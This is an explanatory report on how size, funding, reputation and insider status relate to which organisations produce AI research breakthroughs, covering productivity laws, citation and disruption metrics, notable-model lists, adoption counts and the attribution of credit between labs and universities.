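# Which organisations produce AI research breakthroughs: the roles of size, funding, reputation and insider status

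## The question and the background needed to answer it

Companies, universities, start-ups and independent researchers all do research in artificial intelligence (AI). A small part of their work produces breakthroughs, which are technical advances that change what later AI systems can do or how people build them. A standard example is the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use. Forecasters want to know which organisations will make the next breakthrough, and whether an organisation's size, funding, reputation or inside access helps to predict it. The question covers advances in AI itself, not discoveries that scientists make with the help of AI, such as a new proof or protein.

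Knowing which organisations produce breakthroughs would help government offices, investors and safety researchers choose which groups to follow closely, since they cannot follow them all. It may also help them estimate the chance that a small group nobody follows will make a decisive advance, a worry related to the long dispute over whether a small team could reach human-level AI alone.

The two uses require different numbers. If five large labs each have a 10% chance of a breakthrough in a given year, and 500 small groups each have a 0.1% chance, then any one lab is a hundred times as likely to succeed as any one small group. An observer with time for five organisations should therefore follow the five labs. But the small groups together would average half a breakthrough a year, the same as the labs together, so half of all breakthroughs would come from groups the observer wasn't following.

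### The organisations and the resources they use

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and *Leading AI companies*, a page where the research institute Epoch AI tracks the main developers, describes the whole group as a handful. Many other companies do AI research without competing at the frontier, often to support a product such as chips or phones. Universities train most of the researchers and publish most of the papers. Start-ups are young companies that usually depend on investors' money, and independent researchers work without an institution behind them. These categories overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic were small start-ups before they became frontier labs, and Google DeepMind is a division of a much larger company.

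How important each kind of organisation looks depends on what one counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, attributes 68% of AI papers in 2024 to universities and 11% to companies. Epoch AI keeps a curated list of notable models, chosen for their performance, citations, use, historical importance or training cost. But of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies produced 87, universities working alone produced one, and companies and universities together produced five.

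All these organisations draw on people, compute and data. Researchers measure compute, the computing power used to train models and run experiments, in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or, for a data centre's capacity, in operations per second. They often express capacity as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic at probably more than one million at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would give OpenAI roughly a tenth. Even the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's lab may devote less than half of their chips to frontier research. Much of the world's compute therefore lies outside the frontier labs, so a lack of chips elsewhere is not a reason to rule out an advance from there.

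Data means the text, images, code and recorded human judgements that a model learns from. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the size of the datasets behind several of their largest models, so outsiders can no longer reliably compare how much data labs use.

### Size, funding, reputation and insider status

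Size here means the number of people doing research, which is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a public database, relies on company statements and press reports of full-time staff. It counts only the main AI division at Google but everyone at OpenAI, including support staff. Total headcount is also a poor measure of research effort at a company that is building a sales force. Epoch AI's analysis of job postings found that sales and related work was the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Headcount also leaves out the part of the work that software now does. By Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) was doubling roughly every month.

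Funding is the money an organisation raises or spends, including what it spends on compute. Epoch AI's database records the yearly cost of compute, mostly cloud rental, and leaves out the upfront cost of building a data centre. A lab that rents its chips and a lab whose parent company owns them may report very different costs for the same experiments.

Reputation is an organisation's standing among researchers and investors. It is useful in a forecast only if it predates the breakthrough, because producing a breakthrough makes researchers famous.

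Insider status is the loosest of the four terms. It can mean training in the field, contacts among its leading researchers, or access to a leading lab's unpublished work and computers, and a person can have any one of these without the others. An organisation with no earlier record at the frontier can also be staffed by insiders. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, leads the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, heads another start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, is its chief scientist. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, could confirm that between five and nine of Thinking Machines Lab's staff had held senior posts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

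Such cases help explain why the four characteristics tend to occur together. A well-known founder finds investors quickly. Their money pays for compute and salaries, the compute attracts more researchers, and those researchers bring their contacts and publish work that adds to the organisation's reputation. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes OpenAI and Anthropic growing from small start-ups to thousands of staff, and the frontier companies in its data had together raised about $100 billion.

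Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked in *Forecasting AI Progress* which indicators are most useful, and their list included compute, talent and investment. But the handful of frontier labs are all large, rich, famous and well connected, so forecasters cannot tell from them which of these traits matters. They can learn more from organisations that have some of these traits but not others, such as a small start-up full of insiders, or a wealthy company that researchers do not much admire.

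### How unequal research output is

A few scientists produce a great deal and most produce very little. Alfred Lotka gave this pattern its classic form. Lotka (1926), in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, counted the entries beside each name in two indexes: 6,891 chemists in *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907–1916 (surnames beginning with A or B only), and 1,325 physicists in a set of historical tables running to 1900. In both, the share of authors with *n* contributions followed a simple rule, now known as Lotka's law:

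f(n) = C / nᵃ, with *a* close to 2.

The best-fitting exponent *a* was 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists. If *a* is exactly 2, the constant C must be 6/π², or 0.608, because the shares must add up to one and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. About 61% of authors should then have a single contribution. Lotka observed 58% for the chemists and 59% for the physicists.

In a field where 100 authors have written one paper each, the law gives 25 authors with two papers, 11 with three, 6 with four, 4 with five, and so on down to a single author with ten. If we stop there and round to whole people, the field has 155 authors and 294 papers. The 13 authors with five or more papers are 8% of the authors and wrote 30% of the papers.

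The physics tables Lotka used matter more for a study of breakthroughs than the chemistry index, because their compiler included only outstanding contributions. The tables showed roughly the same inequality among important results as the index showed among ordinary ones. But Lotka left out firms because a firm's output comes from an unknown number of people. His law therefore describes individuals, and his data don't show that organisations follow it.

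The exponent of 2 also does not hold everywhere, and Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, cautioned against assuming that it does. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications*, collected 9,734 AI papers from 2008–2017 and found that 18,995 of 23,460 authors, or 81%, had written only one. Their figures contradict their conclusion that the inverse-square law holds. The law's prediction of 61% is 20 percentage points too low, and their statistical test tolerates a gap of less than two. An exponent of 2.84 fits to within one percentage point.

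A higher exponent means fewer authors who publish again. The search may account for part of that, because it used the term "artificial intelligence" and so probably missed many machine-learning papers by the same people. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar disagreement in earlier work on computer science, where researchers fitted an exponent of 3 in one study and others replied that 2 fits well enough if the sample includes a large collection of journals.

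For organisations it is more convenient to measure concentration directly. The simplest measure is the share of the top few, say the top three. It ignores how output divides within that group and outside it. The Herfindahl index takes in everyone: square each organisation's share of the total and add up the squares,

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is 1 when one organisation produces everything and falls towards 0 when many produce a little each. If four organisations produce a quarter each, the index is 0.25. If one produces 70% and the other three produce 10% each, the index rises to 0.52, although the top-four share is still 100%.

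Stanford HAI attributes 19 of the 95 notable models in 2025 to OpenAI, 12 to Google, 11 to Alibaba and 7 to Anthropic. The top three account for about 44%. Adding the squared shares of all the listed organisations gives an H of about 0.09, the same as for eleven organisations of equal size. Both results are approximate because a joint model counts once for each partner. The ranking also depends on the period. Meta ranks second for 2014–2025 as a whole, with 86 models to Google's 191, but had only three in 2025.

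The choice of what to count can change the results even more. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) compares the production of language models with influence over benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. The most prolific developer produced about 17% of the models in the dataset. The leading institution in benchmarks had about 31% of the influence over them, and the top ten had over 60%. Part of this gap exists because older benchmarks have had longer to gather users, and adjusting for age reduces the inequality.

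Weighting papers by journal prestige has a similar effect. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) reports that in some fields of Polish science, the top tenth of authors account for more than half of all output when papers in prestigious journals count for more. This weighting is a reasonable way to allow for quality, but it would be a poor way to test whether reputation predicts output, because the measure of output already includes reputation.

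### Why a link between money and breakthroughs need not be causal

Lotka warned that we can infer almost nothing about the process behind such a curve from its shape. The curve could come from lasting differences in talent or money, or from a process in which each success makes the next more likely, even among organisations that started out equal.

Anthropic shows the difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its output also rose. Stanford HAI credits it with 13 notable models through the end of 2025, seven of them from that year. The obvious explanation is that more compute produces more results, and that is surely partly right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) assumes that AI companies improve their technology by adding compute and labour.

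But results also bring in money, which is reverse causation. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $5 billion in the first seven months of 2025 as customers paid for its models, and revenue helps buy chips. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion by August 2026. A forecaster can correct for this by counting only the money an organisation had before its advance, but the correction works only partly because investors sometimes pick winners early.

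Confounding is a different problem, in which a third factor raises both funding and output. In AI, the most likely such factor is the quality of the researchers. Suppose ten strong teams each make two advances a year and ten ordinary teams each make one, whatever their budgets. Investors fund eight of the strong teams and two of the ordinary ones. The funded teams then average 1.8 advances a year and the unfunded teams 1.2, so funding appears to raise output by half even though it has no effect. Comparing funded strong teams with unfunded strong teams would reveal the mistake, but that requires a measure of strength that does not itself depend on funding.

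Strong researchers have good reason to prefer rich labs, which offer more compute and higher pay. There is little direct evidence of how they choose. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) lists 33 publicly reported moves up to August 2026, but it covers only moves among five well-funded labs, so it cannot show how many people left poorer institutions to join them.

Another problem is survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted long enough, or succeeded well enough, to leave a record. Labs seldom announce failed training runs, and a small group whose idea fails may never publish. These missing failures can make money look more effective than it is or small groups look more efficient than they are, depending on whether the failures were at rich labs or in small groups. Epoch AI's list of notable models can't show which way the bias runs, because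 it is a selection of successes and, as Stanford HAI points out, not a census. The list also favours wealthy organisations because a model can qualify based on its training cost, so some of the link between money and notable models comes from the list's own rules.

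## Choosing what counts as a breakthrough

No database records breakthroughs directly, so researchers count things that tend to accompany them, such as citations, record benchmark scores, use by other developers or savings in compute. These measures often give different results. Some also favour rich organisations, or small ones, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

### Citations within a fixed window

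The simplest measure is the number of later papers that cite a work within a set period. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts citations over five years and selects the top tenth of AI papers from each year. The fixed window gives old and new papers the same time to gather citations. Ranking papers within their own year adjusts for the growth in citations over time. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the median number of citations a paper received in its first five years rose from two in the 1980s to nine in the 2000s.

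A high citation count shows that many researchers had some reason to mention a paper. Surveys, datasets and software tools can collect thousands of citations. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, describe an older objection that citation counts measure how much people use a technology but not whether it reinforced or replaced established methods.

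Citations also take time to accumulate. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) summarises the usual advice, which is to wait at least three to five years, so a forecaster can't properly score papers from 2025 until 2028 at the earliest. Citation counts also leave out any work that a lab keeps secret.

### The disruption index

The disruption index is an attempt to separate work that replaces its predecessors from work that extends them. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it for patents in 2017, and Lingfei Wu and two colleagues applied it to scientific papers in 2019. To score a paper, one takes the later papers within a chosen window and sorts them into three groups:

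- n_i is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The index is then

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k).

It runs from −1, when later papers always cite a paper together with its references, to 1, when they always cite it without them. Researchers call papers with negative scores consolidating and those with positive scores disruptive. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite it along with one of its references, and 20 cite only its references. Then D = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40.

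For example, the Transformer paper cites the paper that introduced the LSTM, an older network design for text and other sequences, but not the earlier work that the LSTM paper drew on. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) explains that this citation therefore counts as disruptive for the LSTM paper.

There is some evidence that the index is consistent with expert opinion. For *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025), 20 scholars nominated disruptive and consolidating papers in 190 responses. The index matched every nomination for the most disruptive paper and all but six for the most consolidating. The disruptive nominees averaged 0.21, a score in the top 1% of all papers. But the scholars had seen examples of each type before they answered, and Lingfei Wu, who helped to popularise the index, co-wrote the study.

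Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with only three citations scores 0.33 on the index if two of the citing papers don't cite its references. They also reanalysed the data behind a study of scientists' ages and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%. China's share was 26.9%. The ten highest-scoring countries averaged 2,608 authors each, and the ten lowest-scoring averaged 40,348. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that the scores partly reflect the citing habits of small or poorly funded research systems. If they are right, the index could make small organisations look more inventive than they are, which is a serious problem for studies of the effect of size.

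Simultaneous discovery causes a different error. R&D World, a trade publication, describes two physics groups that found the same particle, published in the same journal issue and cited each other. Later authors cited both papers, so each paper's citations counted towards n_j instead of n_i, and both scores fell from the top few per cent of papers to the bottom 1%. AI groups often publish similar ideas within weeks of each other, so the same error probably occurs in AI.

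The index's most awkward problem for AI is how it handles famous references. The Transformer was trained with Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, so the paper cites it. Thousands of later papers use and cite both, so they count in n_j, as if they were returning to the Transformer's predecessors. Papers that cite Adam for some unrelated purpose count in n_k. In the example above, a single famous reference could raise n_k from 20 to 320. D would then fall from 0.40 to 0.10, although the work had replaced just as much as before. The same change would raise a consolidating paper's score from −0.40 to −0.10. Leibel and Bornmann treat this inconsistency as a threat to the validity of the index.

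Researchers have proposed many fixes. One leaves out n_k. Another, DI₅, counts a later paper in n_j only if it cites at least five of the original paper's references, so most papers that use Adam would no longer count against the Transformer. Leibel and Bornmann found that DI₅ agrees better with other evidence of disruption than the original index does. Liang, Jiang and Hou (2020), in *Same data may bring conflict results*, studied Nobel laureates' papers and found that different time windows can lead to contradictory conclusions.

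The index gives small and mixed values for landmark papers on language processing. *Citations Are Late* (2026) reports that the index classes BERT, an influential Google language model from 2018, as consolidating. But the scoring guide in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses BERT as a model case of disruption, because it turned the field towards training a general model first and adapting it afterwards. The guide also uses the Transformer as a model case. *Citations Are Late* gives no score for the Transformer because it has no clean record in OpenAlex, a large open citation database.

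### The dispute over declining disruption

The index became famous in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become steadily less disruptive since the Second World War. They had analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the result to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, n_j and n_k must both be zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score from the 2023 charts, though they remained in the analysis. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had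 some. Records with missing references were more common in the early years, which made old research look more disruptive than it was. Without the entries that scored 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank considerably for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline survives the correction. They applied the critics' own statistical model to the original data and found that the predicted score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also found that a fifth of the critics' main database was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides, which never had references. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, 48 were in Web of Science, the database used for the 2023 result, and 45 of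 those had their references recorded properly there.

The last point weakens the claim that missing references explain the whole decline. But the decline that remains after bad records are removed could still be caused by the growth of reference lists, from an average of 7 entries per article in *Nature* in 1970 to 51 in 2020. Longer lists increase n_k, which pushes D towards zero even if papers replace one another as often as before. Petersen and colleagues controlled for this in 7.8 million papers from 1995–2015 and found trends no larger than noise.

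In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) respond that the period starts after the steepest part of the decline, and that the analysis left out papers with more than 1,000 citations. They list 105 studies, most of which report a decline, and some of those use product features or patent text instead of citations. Park, Leahey and Funk co-authored the list, so it is not an independent assessment, but the studies that avoid citations are harder to dismiss.

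*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on August 12, 2026. The critique's title had softened to the claim that data artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. The critics' university, VUB in Brussels, still maintains that almost all of the decline disappears after correction. The Economist reported that the two sides also disagree over whether the critics rebuilt the Web of Science data properly. The faulty records clearly exaggerated the decline. Some decline probably remains, but it is unsettled how much of it reflects a change in research and how much a change in citing habits.

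AI may be an exception to any general trend. The list by Wu and colleagues includes one study that found rising disruption in AI papers after 2014 and another that found falling disruption in AI patents. Someone comparing organisations does not need to settle the historical trend, but should exclude papers with no recorded references and compare papers from the same year with similar numbers of references.

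### Novelty and late recognition

Atypicality is a measure of how unusual a paper's sources are when taken together. Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2013. For every pair of journals in the reference list, they compared how often papers cite the two together with how often this would happen by chance:

z = (observed frequency − expected frequency) / standard deviation.

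If chance would produce 50 joint citations of two sources, with a standard deviation of 10, and the actual number is 30, then the pair's z-score is −2 and the pairing is unusual. A paper has one score for each pair of sources it cites. The median measures how conventional its sources are overall, and the tenth percentile measures how unusual its rarest combinations are. Lower scores mean more novelty, although some researchers reverse the sign.

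Atypicality has one great advantage for forecasters, who can calculate it on the day a paper appears. But it favours papers that borrow from distant fields, even if the borrowing produces nothing useful, and it can miss a new idea in a paper with ordinary references. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) gives the example of Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, a foundation of computer science. Atypicality rates it as conventional, while the disruption index gives it 0.71. Atypicality may work especially badly in AI, where most papers cite the same few conferences.

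Novel work can also take longer to gain recognition. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied papers from 2001 across all fields. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of less closely related journals. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the top cited in their first few years, but more likely to be among the most-cited 1% in the long run. Their citation counts also varied more, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected.

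A short citation window therefore undercounts the successes of organisations that take unusual approaches. The delay may be shorter in AI, where researchers read and cite each other's work before formal publication. But a study that compares organisations should at least check whether a longer window changes how they rank.

### Record-setting models and lists of notable models

Another approach is to count the models that achieved the best known result on some task when they came out. This measure is closer than citations to what AI developers care about. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the rulebook for its model database, normally requires a model to have set a record on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark is recognised if it has at least 100 citations, ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue.

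A record reveals little about where the improvement came from. A developer can set one by training a familiar design on more data and compute, or by combining methods that other groups invented. Tiny improvements count as much as large ones. Researchers often add conditions, which changes what they are measuring. The 173 models that Liang, Zhuang and colleagues studied had set records, but had also been cited at least 1,000 times, become widely accepted and been used in large projects.

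Epoch AI's list of notable models is broader still. A trained model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it improved on the best known performance;
- it has more than 5,000 citations;
- it has more than one million monthly users;
- it has comparable historical significance;
- it cost more than $1 million to train in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
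- Epoch AI's staff judge it equally notable for some other reason.

Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* republishes the data but shortens the cost rule to "over one million dollars". Under the full rule, the threshold rises once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million. If that model cost $500 million, the threshold would be $5 million.

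The cost rule can greatly exaggerate the effect of money on output. Two equally inventive companies might each train ten models, two of which set records. If one spends $100,000 per model and the other $10 million, a $5 million threshold would put two of the first company's models on the list and all ten of the second's. A researcher would find that funding multiplies output by five, but the entry rule would have created the whole difference. Dropping the models that qualify only on cost would fix this problem. Money could still help a company set records or attract users, but that would be a real effect.

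The criteria have also changed. The 2024 rules, given in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, had no cost test and required only 1,000 citations. Epoch AI's main data page still gives the lower figure. Two studies of "notable models" may therefore have used different lists, so researchers should state which version they used.

Coverage is also uneven. In June 2026 the wider database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. Because an entry must be a trained model, the list leaves out theoretical work and general tools, including the training algorithms that almost every model on it needed.

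### Adoption counts and compute-equivalent gain

An adoption count is the number of leading models, such as the 20 best language models, that use a given method. Cottier and colleagues have used adoption counts to compare companies. This measure fits the second half of the definition of a breakthrough, a change in how people build AI systems, better than the other measures do. It also credits methods that never appeared in a record-setting model of their own.

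The main weakness of judging a method by its adoption in leading models is that a minor convenience can be as widely adopted as a major advance. The result also depends on which models count as leading and on whether a modified version of a method counts as the same method. Secrecy is a growing problem, since outsiders can't check which methods a closed model uses. Adoption also takes time, as citations do.

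Compute-equivalent gain measures the size of an improvement instead of its popularity. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the function f(C) for which training with the new method on compute C/f(C) matches the performance of training with the old method on compute C. If f(C) is 4 when C is 10²¹ FLOP, the new method needs only 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match the old one.

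The gain is a function because a method may save more compute at one scale than at another, so a single figure is of little use without the amount of compute and the method used for comparison. Multiplying separate gains together can also overstate the total. Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements combined saved less than their individual gains implied. If the old method stops improving before it reaches the new one's performance, the gain has no finite value.

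The measure also misses advances that help in ways other than reducing training compute. FlashAttention, for example, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions makes it far more useful but does not make the original training more efficient. Measuring a gain takes careful experiments with both the new method and the one it replaces, so estimates exist for relatively few innovations.

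### AlexNet, Adam and the Transformer compared

Three well-known advances show how much the choice of measure can matter. University of Toronto researchers built AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in 2012. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published Adam, a method for training neural networks, in 2014. The Transformer, a neural-network architecture, followed in 2017.

| Measure | AlexNet | Adam | Transformer |
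|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 citations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record at release | Yes, by a wide margin | No | Yes |
| Fits Epoch AI's rules for notable models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Use in today's leading language models | Almost none | Common, mostly in a variant called AdamW | Nearly universal |
| Compute-equivalent gain | No standard estimate | 1.67 | About 77 at 2017 compute levels |

AlexNet ranks first if breakthroughs are judged by the records they set. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The Transformer set records in machine translation, but by a smaller margin. Adam isn't ranked because it is a method for training models, not a model.

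The Transformer ranks first by adoption in language models, with Adam close behind and AlexNet last. AlexNet would have ranked near the top in a count of image-recognition models from 2014. Its design has since gone out of use, but it did a great deal to persuade researchers that large neural networks were worth building, and adoption counts don't measure that kind of influence.

Compute-equivalent gain puts the Transformer far ahead of Adam, but the comparison is not quite fair. Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer against the LSTM, and AdamW against a carefully tuned version of an older training algorithm called SGD. They also found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer with SGD when each training step used more than 128 examples. Part of Adam's value is that it works without such careful tuning, which a compute ratio doesn't measure. AlexNet has no comparable figure,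 and researchers have instead used its performance as the fixed target for measuring later progress in image recognition.

A citation threshold can't separate AlexNet, Adam and the Transformer. The disruption index would not separate them well either, since the Adam paper cites AlexNet and the Transformer paper cites Adam. All three drew mostly on earlier work in machine learning and computer vision or language, so atypicality would probably not identify any of them.

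### Which measure suits which question

Adoption counts are the best starting point for identifying which organisations invent the methods that others build on. The counts should cover more than one date and more than one type of model, to avoid missing a case like AlexNet. Estimates of compute-equivalent gain, where they exist, can help separate large advances from merely popular ones.

The same two measures are the safest for testing the effect of funding, because neither includes spending in its definition. Epoch AI's list can be used for this only after removing the models that qualify on cost alone. The list and benchmark records are better suited to predicting who will build the most capable or widely used models. For example, a government office that wants to know where powerful systems will appear next year may not care who invented their methods.

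Citations work best for judging older, published research, when they are counted over at least five years and compared among papers from the same year and subfield. The disruption index can help show whether a paper replaced earlier work, but it is too fragile to be the only basis for ranking organisations, particularly those of different sizes. Atypicality is useful mainly for finding unusual new papers for an expert to read.

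A forecast also needs a measure that two people would apply the same way. "Group X will make a breakthrough by 2029" leaves too much room for argument afterwards. A better version would credit the method's first publication, and require at least five of the ten best open-weight language models on a named benchmark to use the method by a fixed date. Restricting the test to open-weight models makes the answer easier to check, because anyone can download and inspect their files.

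## Crediting a breakthrough to the right organisation

Researchers can rank methods by adoption counts or compute-equivalent gains, but to compare organisations they also have to decide who invented each method. That is often difficult because inventors may have several employers or change jobs, databases mislabel many papers, and some leading labs have become more secretive.

### Dividing the credit

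The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Find the earliest public description of the method, including preprints (papers that authors post online before formal publication).
2. Record where each author worked when the research took place.
3. Divide the credit if the authors worked for different organisations.
4. Add up each organisation's credits. For an adoption count, multiply each credit by the number of leading models that use the method.

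The result can depend heavily on how the credit is divided. Layer normalisation, for example, is a method from 2016 that keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a stable range. Its authors were Jimmy Lei Ba and Jamie Ryan Kiros of the University of Toronto, and Geoffrey Hinton, who worked for both Toronto and Google. Google's credit ranges from a sixth of the innovation to all of it:

| Rule | Toronto | Google |
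|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every organisation | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares for each organisation | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Equal shares for each author, split between that author's employers | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Full credit, companies only | 0 | 1 |

Giving every organisation on a paper full credit is simple, but it counts joint work more than once and so favours organisations that collaborate a lot. Dividing credit by author avoids this, but treats all authors as equal contributors. Neither method credits an organisation that supplied the compute but no authors.

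Researchers also need a rule for what counts as one organisation. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with another Google lab in 2023. Stanford HAI classes DeepMind's models as Google's for the whole period, while other studies treat DeepMind as a separate company. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Microsoft Research Asia (612 papers) separately from the rest of Microsoft (407). Alibaba, with 544, ranks between the two but would fall well behind a single Microsoft entry.

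### A count of language-model innovations

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) applied this procedure to the methods behind large language models. Its data end in June 2023, so the results are historical and don't show who leads today.

They chose 25 companies by combining two scores, one for citations of AI papers and one for notable AI systems, then dropped two that owed their place to a single unusual paper. For the remaining 23, they collected 66,175 papers from OpenAlex, an open citation database, and counted each paper's citations in its year of publication and the next three years. They gave every company with an author on a paper full credit for it. This choice made little difference, because only 3.6% of the papers had authors from more than one of the selected companies.

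Google and Microsoft led in total papers and citations. OpenAI had the fewest papers of the 23 companies but was among the leaders in citations per author, with 96 a year, compared with 47 for DeepMind and 26 for Microsoft.

Cottier and colleagues studied innovations by starting from a survey of large language models and tracing each method to its earliest paper. They kept 26 innovations whose papers had at least one author in industry and that appeared in at least one of the ten largest publicly documented language models. The list includes the Transformer, mixed-precision training (which saves computing time by storing some numbers less exactly) and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. They then read the papers on the ten models to see which innovations each model used.

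| Company | Innovations | Adoptions in ten models | Adoptions per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Google led because it had more innovations, not because other developers adopted each one more often. About four of the ten models used a typical innovation, whichever of the three companies it came from, so counting adoptions gave almost the same picture here as counting innovations.

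### How easily the ranking changes

The totals depend on how many separate innovations one counts within a single method. Google's 14 innovations come from 11 papers, and the Transformer paper accounts for three of them. Counting the innovations in a typical language model of the period could add three to Google's total for what many engineers would consider one design: the Transformer, its simplified "decoder" form, and training it to predict the next word. Any list of this kind has the same problem, including Matthew Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations.

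Some entries are also open to dispute. Cottier and colleagues credited OpenAI with "prompting for in-context learning", which means putting examples of a task in a model's instructions so that the model can do the task without further training. They accepted that not everyone would call this an innovation. Without this entry, OpenAI and Meta would have swapped places. OpenAI led Meta by six adoptions, so the entry must account for at least seven of OpenAI's 19.

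Finding the earliest source can be just as difficult. Pre-normalisation, which moves the normalisation step earlier in each layer of a Transformer, makes large models easier to train. Cottier and colleagues credit it to a Meta paper, the earliest they could find that applied the idea to a Transformer. But the developers of Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model, cited OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT instead, and the GPT-2 paper cites earlier work on image recognition. If Cottier and colleagues had chosen differently, Meta would have had two innovations in the survey instead of three. They left out weight decay, a common way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, because its history goes back to mathematics from the 1940s.

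Restricting the comparison to companies had a large effect on some papers. Layer normalisation counted as Google's because Hinton also worked there, although most of its authors worked only at Toronto. Adam was left out because it had only academic authors. Jimmy Ba co-wrote both papers while at Toronto. The full dataset includes Adam and other academic work, but the published ranking cannot show how much universities contributed.

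Secrecy had already affected the results in 2023. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were large enough to qualify, but too little was public about their methods to include them. The final sample of ten models had three from DeepMind, two from Meta and none from OpenAI. Companies are likely to use their own methods, so leaving out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 probably lowered OpenAI's count.

Google still ranks first under any one of these changes, but the order of OpenAI and Meta can change. Cottier and colleagues urge particular caution with the innovation results. A ranking like this should at least come with a second version that uses a different rule for dividing credit and leaves out the most disputed entries.

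### Errors in the affiliation records

Most researchers cannot check tens of thousands of papers by hand, so they rely on the employers listed in a database. These lists contain serious errors. One database, OpenAlex, credited the University of Toronto's AlexNet (2012) to OpenAI, which did not exist until 2015. A journal had reprinted the paper in 2017, when one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. OpenAlex also mixed up the authors, listing Sutskever under Google and Geoffrey Hinton under OpenAI.

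The reprint had 18,199 citations by late 2023. OpenAI's own papers in the study had about 20,000 in total, counted over a shorter period for each paper. Cottier and colleagues removed the reprint by hand, but an automatic ranking would have included it.

OpenAlex also missed much of OpenAI's work, including the paper on GPT-3, its best-known language model at the time. A search for papers that mentioned OpenAI in the authors' addresses found 236, but OpenAlex had labelled only 81 of them correctly. Cottier and colleagues added 82 papers after checking OpenAI's website. Total citations rose from about 13,000 to 20,000, but the average number of authors a year nearly doubled, from 16 to 31. OpenAI's yearly citations per author therefore fell from 163 to 96, which means the uncorrected figure was 70% too high.

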